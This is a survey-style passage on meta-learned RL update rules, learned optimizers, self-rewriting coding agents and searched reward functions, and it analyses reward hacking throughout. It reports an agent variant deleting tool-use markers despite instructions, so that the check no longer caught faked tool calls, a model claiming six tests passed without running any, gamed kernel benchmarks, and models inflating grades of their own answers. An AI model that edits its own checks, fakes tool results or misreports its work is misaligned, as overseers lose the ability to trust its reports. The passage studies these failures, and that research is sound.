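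Training every policy to the end takes a lot of compute. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) introduced MetaGenRL, which avoids this with a critic that predicts the return from an action. MetaGenRL updates a policy with the learned loss, uses the critic to estimate the return from the new policy's actions, and differentiates back through the update to improve the loss. The learned loss could train new agents in entirely different environments, where RL² generalized poorly. But the loss is scored by the critic's estimate instead of the reward itself. A loss that steered policies towards actions whose return the critic overestimates would presumably score well until the critic's own training corrected the error.

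### Rules discovered from experience

These methods still relied on people for some of the main ideas, such as the value function. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) left even that to the outer loop. Under its rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), an agent outputs its action probabilities and a vector of 30 numbers that have no meaning at first. The rule reads 20 steps of experience backwards. For each step, it computes how much more or less likely the chosen action should become and what the 30 numbers should have been. The outer loop adjusts the rule so that the agents it trains get more reward.

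The researchers ran 960 lifetimes in parallel, in small gridworlds and in chains of states where the first action decides a reward that arrives only at the end. The 30 numbers came to encode expected future reward, so the outer loop had learned its own version of the value function. The researchers then used the rule to train agents on Atari games, which are very different from its training environments, and the agents reached superhuman scores on 14 of the 57 games. Overall, the rule still performed worse than A2C, a standard algorithm designed by people. The researchers also chose the best of their rules by its results on two of the Atari games, so Atari was not a fully independent test.

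DiscoRL, the 2025 rule by Oh and colleagues, came from the same approach on a much larger scale. Many agents, each in its own environment, learned from one shared network that started out as a random update rule, and the outer loop changed the network to improve their performance. The researchers discovered the first version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games and tested it on two unfamiliar collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103. Both versions also trained agents in Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were in neither training set. The rule performed well in unfamiliar environments with radically different observations and actions, and with agents much larger than those used to discover it. Its performance improved when the training set included more environments and more varied ones. Some of the predictions that agents learn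 to make under the rule concern large rewards a moderate time ahead.

If the rule's strength comes from its training environments, its quirks may too. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) ran the discovery procedure on 16 randomly generated neural environments instead of games, and it is unclear whether longer training there would produce a competitive rule. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested Disco103 in settings where an agent's partners are also learning, and found that it behaved differently from MAPPO, a hand-designed method for groups of agents. Tuning the learning rate and the amount of randomness hardly changed Disco103's results. The paper therefore attributes the difference to the rule itself, so anyone who adopts a discovered rule also adopts some behavior that nobody chose.

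### Withholding information from the rule

An outer loop will use any regularity that raises the score. Suppose the treasure in every training gridworld were in the top left corner, and the update rule received the agent's direction of movement as an input. The rule could make "up" and "left" more likely regardless of the rewards. Its agents would do well in training, even though the rule had not learned how to use rewards to improve their behavior.

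LPG can't do this, because it receives neither the agent's observations nor the action it took. Its inputs are the reward, the discount factor, a flag for the end of an episode, the probability the agent gave to the action it chose, and the agent's predictions for the current and next states. This restriction also lets the rule work in environments with different observations and actions. Oh and colleagues also cleared LPG's memory at the end of each episode. In preliminary experiments this improved results in new environments, and they think it did so by making patterns specific to one environment harder to exploit.

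MetaGenRL has a similar protection. The outer loop can change the policy only through a loss with 15,000 parameters, while the policy and critic have 384,000. A poor rule may also score well once by luck. The 2023 survey describes a search over loss formulas that guards against this by discarding the oldest candidates rather than the worst, so a formula stays in the population only if it does well again when retrained.

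All of this guards against rules that fit the training environments too closely, but it doesn't help if the outer loop measures the score at the wrong time.

### A score taken too soon

Each outer-loop update requires a run of inner training, and the outer loop may need thousands of updates. Designers therefore score a learned optimizer after perhaps a hundred steps and hope that it also works for a hundred thousand. Wu, Ren and colleagues showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) that scoring over a short horizon favours step sizes that are far too small for longer training.

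An example with two weights, x and y, shows why. Both should be 0. The loss curves steeply in x, with a curvature of 1, and gently in y, with a curvature of 0.01. At the start, x² is 0.01 and y² is 100. The gradient for x has random noise with a variance of 1, like the noise that comes from computing gradients on a small sample of data. The gradient for y has no noise.

A step of size α multiplies x by 1 − α and adds noise with variance α². It multiplies y by 1 − 0.01α. Weighting each squared error by its curvature, and leaving out constants, the expected loss after one step is

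$$S(\alpha)=0.01(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2+(1-0.01\alpha)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2.0202α = 0.04, so the best next step has α ≈ 0.0198. It lowers S only slightly, from 1.01 to 1.0096. A step size of 0.5 raises S to 1.24, and nearly all of the increase comes from the noise term.

But almost all of the loss is in y, which takes about ln 2 / (0.01α) steps to halve. That is about 3,500 steps for the small step size and 140 for the large one.

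| | Step size 0.0198 | Step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| S after 1 step | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Steps until y has halved | 3,500 | 138 |
| S after 1,000 steps | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| S after 200 more steps, all of size 0.0198 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

The large step leaves x jittering, but a short run of small steps at the end removes the jitter. The small step never makes up the distance in y. A rule that recalculated the best next step each time would be even slower, because that step shrinks as y does. It would need about 7,500 steps to halve y.

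Wu and colleagues ran the same comparison with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. A schedule planned for the whole run ended with a loss of 4.25, while the greedy schedule, which always took the best next step, ended with 63.86. The planned schedule kept its step size large for the first 50 steps and then began to shrink it. The bias arises only when there is both noise and unequal curvature, as there is in most neural network training. If either is missing, the greedy schedule is optimal. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the researchers tuned one schedule for its loss after 100 steps and another for its loss after 20,000. At step 20,000, the first had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the second.

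This is reward hacking in Skalse and colleagues' sense, with the loss after 100 steps as the proxy for the final loss. Wu and colleagues noticed that a poor outer loop can get stuck at step sizes that happen to work well, so a better outer loop would train worse networks. But the step size is a number with no goals, and the outer loop's selection explains all of the hacking. Unlike population-based training, which selected for a long-term benefit that the inner loop ignored, the outer loop here favors short-term gains.

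A learned optimizer could have the same flaw with no step size to inspect, because its network can make smaller and smaller changes as training goes on. Discovered RL rules may have the flaw too. To save memory, LPG's outer loop covered only five updates at a time, and in one Atari game its agents settled too early on a poor policy. The short horizon might explain that, but the researchers didn't try other lengths.

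Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) say in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that training for learned optimizers still favours short runs, and that this often leaves the optimizers unable to compete with hand-designed ones. Their method shifts computing power to the longer runs where the optimizer fails, and adds supervision from an expert. It substantially improved long runs on language and image models, using less than seven hours of computing on one H100 chip.

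### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An update rule can also be a program. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), language models write candidate rules as executable code. Some systems go further and let an agent rewrite the code it runs on.

The name of the best-known one refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and the code around it: the prompts, the tools and the order in which the agent does things. The model's weights never change. Each round has three steps:

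1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier variants. A high score on a coding benchmark makes a variant more likely to be picked, and having many working children makes it less likely, but every variant has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code.
3. The new variant attempts the benchmark. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

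Keeping the weaker variants helped. The line that led to the best agent included two drops in score, and a version of the method that always built on the latest agent did worse. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off.

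The gains appear to generalize beyond one benchmark. The best SWE-bench variant solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, twice the original agent's share, although it had not been selected for its Polyglot performance. It also kept its advantage when the language model was changed. Typical modifications gave the agent a more precise editing tool or had it make several attempts at a problem and then choose one.

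### A perfect score with the fault still there

Zhang and colleagues then applied the system to a different problem. When its input grew very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one log, its output listed six software tests as passed, although it had run none of them.

To detect faked tool use, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each variant could earn up to one point for logs without such imitations and, once there were none, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. Variant 96 scored 1.67 and partly solved the problem. Variant 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them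 alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so the check found no imitations even though the model could still invent results.

This is wireheading by altering the scoring program's input, as with the button in Metoyer's DoorKey. High scores also make a variant more likely to be chosen as a parent, so a loop without human review would tend to pass the change on to later variants.

It is harder to say whether anything in the system meant to cheat. The edit could pass for routine cleanup, since it replaced the markers with tidier records and the comment beside it reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". The agent also couldn't see the scoring functions when it made the change. But Zhang and colleagues found that this sort of hacking was more frequent when they left the scoring functions visible. Genuine cleanup shouldn't depend much on knowing how the score works, so the agent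 probably used that knowledge in some of those other hacks.

### A system in which reward hacking became rarer

A year later, a similar loop produced the opposite trend. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which a research agent improves programs and an outer loop rewrites the agent. The agent sees a public score while it works on a task, then submits one solution, which the outer loop grades on private data. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its average private grade beats the best so far, so getting better at exploiting the public score doesn't help a rewrite get kept unless the exploit also works on the private data.

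In an eight-day run, the loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent people had developed over two years. The researchers then measured reward hacking on a type of task the loop had never used. The agent had to speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips, and saw only how fast each ran in isolation. The researchers then put the finished kernels into the training programs of real networks to see how much of the speedup remained. The rate of reward hacking was 55 percent for the original agent, 32 percent for the final one, and 39 percent for the agent built by people.

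The sample is small, with only 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the fall is from about 21 cases to 12, and the lead over the human-built agent is three cases. The measure also records only outcomes, not whether the agent meant to game the proxy, and a kernel written in good faith may fail to speed up a larger program. By a similar standard, an earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) found that 73.8 percent of kernel optimizations and 46.8 percent of algorithm optimizations, across three frontier models, improved the proxy without producing real gains.

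The private grade is a plausible cause of the improvement, since it works against rewrites that overfit. But Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which rewrites were responsible. A simpler possible cause is that every prompt for writing code in the final agent now tells the model that private data will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. If the model hacks less because of this instruction, it may still hack as readily as before when it expects no private check. Running the final agent without the instruction would show how much it matters.

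The researchers also point out that the system repaired a broken evaluation when it could have exploited it. One scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The repair is weak evidence of honesty, because the fault lowered the agent's score. A fault that raised the score would have been a better test. The patch also shows that the agent's code could affect the evaluation that graded it, which is the access that wireheading requires.

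Both systems rely on a further proxy. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on coding is also better at improving itself. Srikanth and colleagues tested their own version of this assumption by putting an improved agent in charge of the outer loop. Over three runs, final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent in charge, against 0.782 with the human-built agent, but the runs varied too much to tell which agent did better.

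Other successors change what the outer loop rewards or what the agent may edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by all of its descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This should reduce short-horizon bias, because a change can get credit for gains that appear generations later. It would also favour any hack that descendants inherit, such as removing the markers, which would have raised the score of every later variant. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that in Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, the agent can also edit the procedure that proposes modifications. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² both prevent agents from editing the code that selects agents.

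### Where a goal could be

On its own, a learned optimizer or a rule like LPG doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, because the network calculates each update from its inputs without comparing alternatives. The rule and the agent together carry out a kind of search, since the policy changes step by step in the direction the rule sets. If that direction differed from the one that increases reward, the agent could end up with aims that neither the reward nor the designer had specified.

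In the self-rewriting agents, only the language model could predict that deleting a marker will raise a score. The selection code just ranks scores, and the prompts and tools do nothing until a model uses them. The model's weights stay fixed, so the loop can't have trained a new goal into it, and any tendency to cheat came from its earlier training. However, the loop can write a goal into the prompts, such as "get the highest score you can". That line would direct the whole system, though people could find it by reading the code.

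An experimenter could separate the model's contribution from that of selection by picking parents at random and counting hacks among the proposed modifications before they are scored. Selection would then have no effect, so any hacks would come from the model. If the model proposed more hacks when it could see the scoring code, it would be using what it knew about the score. Zhang and colleagues took a first step by comparing hidden and visible scoring functions, but they report only that hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, without giving counts, and selection was operating in their runs.

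## Reward functions found by search or evolution

An outer loop can change only the reward a learner trains on, leaving its code and update rule fixed. This can be useful because a learner often does better by the designers' own measure when it trains on a different reward.

### The optimal reward problem

Ordinary RL uses the same number to judge the agent and to train it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used two. Fitness, F, scores a whole lifetime by what the designer wants, while the reward, r, trains the learner. The optimal reward is the one whose learner reaches the highest fitness:

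$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in R}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

A(r) is the learner A training on reward r, E is an environment drawn from a distribution P, and h is the history of one lifetime in E. The set of candidate rewards, R, includes the fitness-based reward, which the learner receives exactly when its fitness rises. The optimal reward can therefore never do worse on average than the fitness-based reward.

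Ackley and Littman evolved rewards in 1991. According to Singh and colleagues, these were secondary rewards, signals that a learner normally picks up for itself because they predict a built-in, or primary, reward. Singh and colleagues instead searched for the primary reward and left the agent to learn the rest during its lifetime.

In their first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst. The best penalty was small. The agent lost 0.05 for a hungry step if it was also thirsty and 0.01 if it wasn't. Under some other rewards, the agent was thirsty far less often, but it didn't eat often enough.

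The second experiment, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe in more detail in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used two boxes. A closed box always holds food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the next step after opening the box. Fitness is the amount of food eaten. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave 0.3 or 0.7 for eating, depending on whether one or both boxes were open, and 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half-open and the agent was still hungry. Opening a box doesn't itself add to fitness, so this function also rewards a means of getting food.

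The advantage of rewarding actions that lead to food was clearest when the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. A fitness-based reward gives the agent nothing to learn from in that period. The best reward gave a slightly smaller penalty for opening a box than for doing anything else while hungry, so the agent spent the time learning where the boxes were and how to open them. When food appeared, the agent began eating at almost its full rate.

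### Why the best reward usually differs from fitness

If an agent could see everything relevant, learn without error and live long enough, rewarding it for fitness would produce the fittest behaviour. A different reward helps because real agents do not meet these conditions.

Singh and colleagues show how large the effect can be in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent sees a worm only from the same square. It plans with a model that doesn't track where it has already looked, so it expects food where it found food before.

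| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only (fitness-based) | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent acts at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a bonus for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The agent trained on fitness got stuck and did far worse than chance. The best reward includes a bonus for each action of 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in the same place. The reward for eating is only 0.147. With this reward, the agent still eats because the bonus levels off, so the bonuses for actions it hasn't taken for seven steps or more differ by less than 0.147.

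Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this explanation by varying how many steps ahead the agent could plan, in a version of the grid where it could see the worm. With no planning, the agent acted at random whatever the reward. With eight steps, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, the fitness-based reward was already optimal. Between these extremes, a reward found by search helped, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning would have.

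The optimal reward depends on the learner's weaknesses. Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at every planning depth, and a reward that suits an agent planning only a few steps ahead may be a poor one for an agent that plans further.

A *shaping reward* is a safer kind of extra reward. It speeds up learning without changing which policy is best, so a learner that trains for long enough ends up with the policy it would have learned from the original reward. Singh and colleagues argue that such rewards can't replace a searched one. In the corridors, the agent gets stuck when it follows the policy that is best according to its faulty model. Only a reward that changes which policy is best can prevent this, but such a reward can also lead to a worse policy.

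### Methods of search

Singh and colleagues tried thousands of rewards one by one, which is too slow for larger problems. In 2010, Niekum and colleagues searched with genetic programming, which represents each reward as a small program, then mutates and recombines the programs whose agents do best. Metoyer notes in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) that Niekum's group expected reward search to help most when environments vary or change and when lifetimes are short.

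Gradients make the search more direct. Suppose a reward includes a bonus b for picking up a key, and φ′ stands for the policy's weights after an update that used this bonus. The effect of the bonus on the task return J is

$$\frac{dJ}{db}=\nabla_{\phi'}J\cdot\frac{d\phi'}{db}.$$

The second factor describes how a larger bonus would have changed the update, and the first describes how that change affects performance on the task. If a larger bonus leads to more key pickups, and more pickups lead to more success, the outer loop raises b. Zheng and colleagues used this method on single tasks in 2018, before extending it to whole lifetimes across many tasks. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), the search adjusts the reward during the agent's only lifetime.

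The gradient method requires differentiating through the learner's update. *Black box meta-learning intrinsic rewards for sparse-reward environments* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) avoids this requirement by treating the reward function as an agent. This agent is a recurrent network whose actions are the rewards it outputs, and ordinary RL trains it to output rewards that help the policy succeed. In tests on a simulated robot arm that had only 4,000 steps to learn each task, the learned reward led to more success than either a reward for success alone or a detailed hand-written reward. It worked for new positions of a door or button, but much less well for new kinds of task.

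Pappalardo and colleagues used a hand-written reward to score the outer loop, although they warn that such rewards increase the risk of reward hacking. The outer loop could pass a fault in that reward on to the learned reward, where it would be harder to find because the learned reward is a network rather than a formula.

A language model can also write the reward function as code. In Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, a model writes candidates and an evolutionary search improves them. Metoyer reports that these rewards beat expert-written ones on most of the tasks tested. People can at least read such a reward before using it.

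### How a means becomes an end

A reward for opening boxes is useful only as long as the agent goes on to eat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with three states to show how little it can take for an agent to pursue the means without going on to the end. An agent that tries to leave the start state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and moves to a halfway state, where its reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay, or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the start.

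Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps at the start, one halfway and one at the goal, so it earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer values progress and changes the reward for the halfway state from −1 to 5. Moving on then earns 105 every 102 steps, about 1.03 per step, while staying halfway earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes this reward stays halfway forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Even a reward of 1 for the halfway state, a hundredth of the reward at the goal, would make it stay.

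In general, a proxy $\hat r$ mixes up means and ends if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*,$$

where r is the true reward and V* is the value of a state, meaning the future reward it leads to under the best policy, relative to the average. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of the mix-up. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above 0, however small, the agent in the example does as badly as possible once M is large enough and ε small enough. They expect the same problem in other environments with two features: the agent can't visit the highly rewarded states often, and it can often visit states that are valuable as steps on the way but earn a below-average reward themselves.

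In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level, after which the game ends and gives no more reward. In a 2018 study, agents trained on a reward function learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. People had favoured clips in which the agent was making progress, so the learned function rewarded being on the top rung itself.

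A method that learns a reward from human judgements may never check what a fully trained agent does with it. A search trains agents on every candidate reward and measures their fitness, so a reward that leads them into unfit behaviour scores badly. In Singh and colleagues' search of 54,000 rewards, some rewarded open boxes so heavily that agents didn't take time to eat, and these lost to rewards that produced fitter agents.

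A search that judges reward functions by too few training runs can select unreliable ones. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) evolved three bonuses whose weights changed during training: one for any action with a visible effect, one for unfamiliar states and one for being near the goal. It scored each candidate on a single training run, always with the same random seed, and then retrained the winners with ten seeds. On a version of DoorKey, the winners of all four search algorithms beat the task reward alone. On a second task, the winners of two of the algorithms scored zero on seven of the ten seeds and averaged 0.266, compared with 0.871 for the task reward alone.

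The bonuses could also be exploited. An agent that turns on the spot beside the goal collects both the effect bonus and the nearness bonus at every step, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode. Both bonuses carry a factor of 0.003 and the discount factor is 0.99, so turning for a long time is worth about 0.3 times their combined weight. Reaching the goal quickly is worth about 0.9. Turning is therefore worth more once the combined weight exceeds 3, and the search allowed each weight to rise to about 10. The two schedules that failed gave the bonuses more weight than the two that generalized better. But those two schedules mostly rewarded unfamiliar states, and a score of zero can also mean that an agent never learned the task, so turning on the spot is only one possible explanation.

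### Metoyer's search over four needs

Metoyer tested a searched reward in two ways, first on a task and then on an exploit that the search had never included. The reward has the same form as the hunger-like reward in his earlier DoorKey study, but a search chose its numbers. There are four needs, for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something and toggling (opening or closing) a door or box. The reward at each step is still the fall in total drive, but each need h now has a weight:

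$$V(h)=\sum_k w_k h_k^2 .$$

The weight w lies between −1 and 1. Each need also has a relief (how far an event lowers it) and a refill rate, which may be zero. The search therefore chose twelve numbers. The agent trained on the sum of the task reward and this reward.

Metoyer published the protocol before the search began. One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and moves it towards the best ones. The other drew candidates at random. Each search tried 120 rewards and used each one to train six agents, three on DoorKey and three on UnlockPickup, where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box behind it. That took 1,440 training runs of about two million steps each. Another 120 runs retested the three best rewards from each search with new seeds, for a total of 1,560.

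A reward's score was the average success rate over all of training (the area under the training curve). The three best rewards from CMA-ES all scored lower when retested, while the three best from random search all scored higher. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to select lucky ones, which is consistent with the drop for CMA-ES but doesn't explain why the random-search rewards improved. Metoyer then kept the reward with the highest retest score from each search.

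The CMA-ES reward has positive weights on all four needs, but only the need for new views refills. One pickup, drop or toggle empties the corresponding need for the rest of the episode, so each type of action is rewarded only once. The need's weight determines the size of that reward, since taking a need from its starting level of 0.5 to 0 lowers V by a quarter of its weight.

| Event | Weight | Payment for the first one |
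|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.14 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.16 |
| Drop | 0.966 | 0.24 |
| Toggle | 0.406 | 0.10 |
| All four | | 0.64 |

An agent can't farm this reward by dropping the key and picking it up again.

### A task the search had not used

Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with each reward on each of three tasks. The new task, KeyCorridor, has several rooms, and the agent has to open the side room that holds the key and then unlock the door in front of the target. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes at the end of training.

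| Average area (runs solved out of 20) | KeyCorridor, not used in the search | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES reward | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Random-search reward | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Task reward alone | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Bonus for new views | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

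The CMA-ES reward clearly helped on the new task, KeyCorridor. The hand-designed reward did much better, but it used information about that task that the searched rewards lacked. It rewarded new views on every task, but on KeyCorridor the only pickup that counted was the key, and the only door that counted was the one locked at the start. On UnlockPickup, where any pickup and any door counted, the hand-designed reward did far worse than the searched rewards.

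Metoyer suggests that the CMA-ES reward did less well on KeyCorridor because it rewards toggling only for the first door the agent opens, which leaves no toggling reward for the locked one. If that's right, the feature that prevents farming also limits how well the reward transfers. The records don't show which doors the agents opened, so the explanation is untested.

On the tasks used in the search, the CMA-ES reward wasn't measurably better than the random one. Metoyer thinks only four yes-or-no choices may matter: positive weights on pickups and toggles, and no refilling of either need. One in sixteen random candidates has all four, so 120 draws would produce seven or eight such rewards on average.

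### A reset action the search had not included

For the second test, Metoyer used the rewired "done" action from his earlier study, which sets every need to zero. No environment in the search had included this action. Taken at the start of an episode, it immediately gives a reward of 0.64, as much as a new view, a pickup, a drop and a toggle combined. Metoyer predicted before the test that learning would collapse. He trained 40 new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward, half of them with the rewired action.

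| | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Average area | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs solved out of 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Intrinsic reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Presses per episode, last tenth of training | 0.0 | 39.4 |

The agents with the reset action earned more intrinsic reward, nearly the maximum possible in an episode, but mostly failed at the task. Their average area was below the 0.286 that agents reached with the task reward alone, though those agents had different seeds.

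The form of the reward explains much of this. After one press, the needs for pickups, drops and toggles are at zero and never refill, so the key and the door give no reward for the rest of the episode. The agent has collected the reward early, and without the guidance that had made it useful, has little left to learn from. This also explains why the agent didn't press the button obsessively late in training. It pressed on 7.9 percent of steps, compared with 14.3 percent for an agent choosing at random among seven actions. Its other actions also remained close to random.

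The outer loop can't have selected for button pressing, because the button didn't exist during the search. Ordinary RL reinforced the pressing within each run, and the results give no evidence that the agents represented reward as a goal.

### What selection can protect against

Metoyer concludes that a search can select only against failures that its environments contain. The collapse supports part of this conclusion, since selection gave no protection against an exploit that was absent from the search environments. The search may even have made the exploit worse. Candidates with a positive weight on toggles had an average search score of 0.351, compared with 0.075 for those with a negative weight, and the pattern was the same for pickups. Positive weights guide the agent to the key and the door, but they also let it gain reward from the reset.

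The evidence comes from one exploit, one reward and one task, with no penalty for pressing the button. The random-search reward would be an informative second case. Its weights add up to 0.70, so a reset at the start would earn a reward of only about 0.17.

The other half of the claim is that selection protects against exploits that agents could use during the search. They could farm reward by repeatedly dropping and picking up a key or opening and closing a door, and neither selected reward has a refill for pickups or toggles. Across all 240 candidates, those without a refill for pickups averaged 0.338, compared with 0.156 for those with one. Among the random candidates alone, the averages were closer, at 0.176 and 0.107. These results fit the idea that selection removed rewards that agents could farm. But Metoyer looked for these patterns only after seeing the search results, and the hand-designed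 reward, whose needs all refill, did best on DoorKey.

Nobody has yet run the search with the reset action included, but the twelve numbers can be set to remove the incentive to reset. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for new views, 0.4 for pickups, 0.4 for toggles and −1 for drops, and that the need for drops never refills and is unaffected by dropping something. The weights add up to zero, so a reset at the start gives no reward. After the agent has seen a new view, picked up the key and opened the door, it has received a reward of 0.25, and a reset would subtract 0.25. The need for drops would serve only to discourage resetting.

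An agent could still game that reward with a slightly different button. A button that emptied only the need for pickups would give the agent a reward of 0.1 without it touching a key. Sasnauskas and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained agents against poisoned rewards. The training protected agents much less against attackers that adapted.

Selection can sometimes do better than this, as the fall in reward hacking on unfamiliar tasks in AIDE² suggests. But the loop in AIDE² could add a general instruction to the agent's prompts to prefer robust solutions. Twelve numbers attached to four events can't encode anything so general. A fair test would run Metoyer's search with the reset action present, then give new agents the button that empties only one need. If the reward function held up against the reset action but failed with the new button, selection would have protected only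 against the exploit present during the search.

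## Inner rewards that an agent can pay itself

The reset action in DoorKey lets an agent earn reward for satisfied needs without making progress in the grid. An agent with such an action may neglect its task because neglect earns more. This is *gaming by incentive*, and the reward is at fault. If the task would have earned more but the agent's learning algorithm never gets it to do the task, the neglect is *gaming by learner failure*. The two can look identical from outside, so telling them apart requires calculating how much the agent could earn with and without doing the task.

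In Metoyer's design, pressing the reset button empties the needs, and a second press straight afterwards gives almost no reward. If every press gave 0.75 instead, the agent could collect 480 over the 640 steps of a DoorKey episode. Pressing would then be the best policy, because the goal is worth less than 1. It is harder to work out whether pressing is also the best policy in Metoyer's design.

### Grading one's own work

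In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting prove that manipulating a reward is the best policy under certain conditions. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that one action, a_w, is always available and yields an observed reward of 1 in every state. They also assume that task actions can affect the observed reward only by changing the state, and that they yield at most r_task, which is less than 1.

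Taking a_w forever earns V = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can earn more. An agent that takes a task action a instead gets at most r_task for that step and at most V from the next step on. Writing Q*(s, a) for the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards,

$$Q^*(s,a_w)=1+\gamma V,\qquad Q^*(s,a)\le r_{\text{task}}+\gamma V .$$

The future is worth at most γV either way, so manipulation wins by at least 1 − r_task, which is more than 0.

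If r_task is 0.8, the agent gives up at least 0.2 in reward for each step of honest work, whatever the discount factor. The proof depends on the assumptions that manipulation always works, carries no penalty and doesn't end the episode.

A language model whose reward is the grade it gives its own answers meets the lemma's assumptions, because it can always give a 1, even when an accurate grade would be lower. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades. It doesn't predict bad answers, since the model can also give a 1 to a good answer, but the reward doesn't encourage good answers either.

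Africa and Ting tested this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. They scored the summaries by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. They trained each model for 500 rounds with REINFORCE under three conditions. In the control condition, the model only answered, and the external score was its reward. In the "honest" condition, it also graded itself, but the reward was still the external score. In the self-grade condition, its own grade was the reward. The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from whether the model's grade was its reward.

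When Llama's own grades set its reward for summarizing articles, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries when the grades set the reward and about 0.55 when they didn't. The model was already overconfident, and control over the reward made this much worse. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 in the self-grade condition. In the honest condition, it was near zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic.

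Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make inflation more attractive, but part of the difference may have a simpler cause. Inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy, so a model that is usually right has little room for it, and even the control model scored low on summaries.

Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while it inflated its grades. It had probably retained a skill from its earlier training that the new reward didn't erode. Africa and Ting suggest instead that capable models may treat the task and the grade as separate rewards that add up, but a correct answer earned nothing in this condition.

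REINFORCE makes high grades more likely whenever the model happens to write them. The resulting tendency to write high grades is enough to produce the results, even if the model doesn't have reward as a goal. The experiment shows what this kind of reward encourages in two models of modest size, with the simplest possible form of manipulation.

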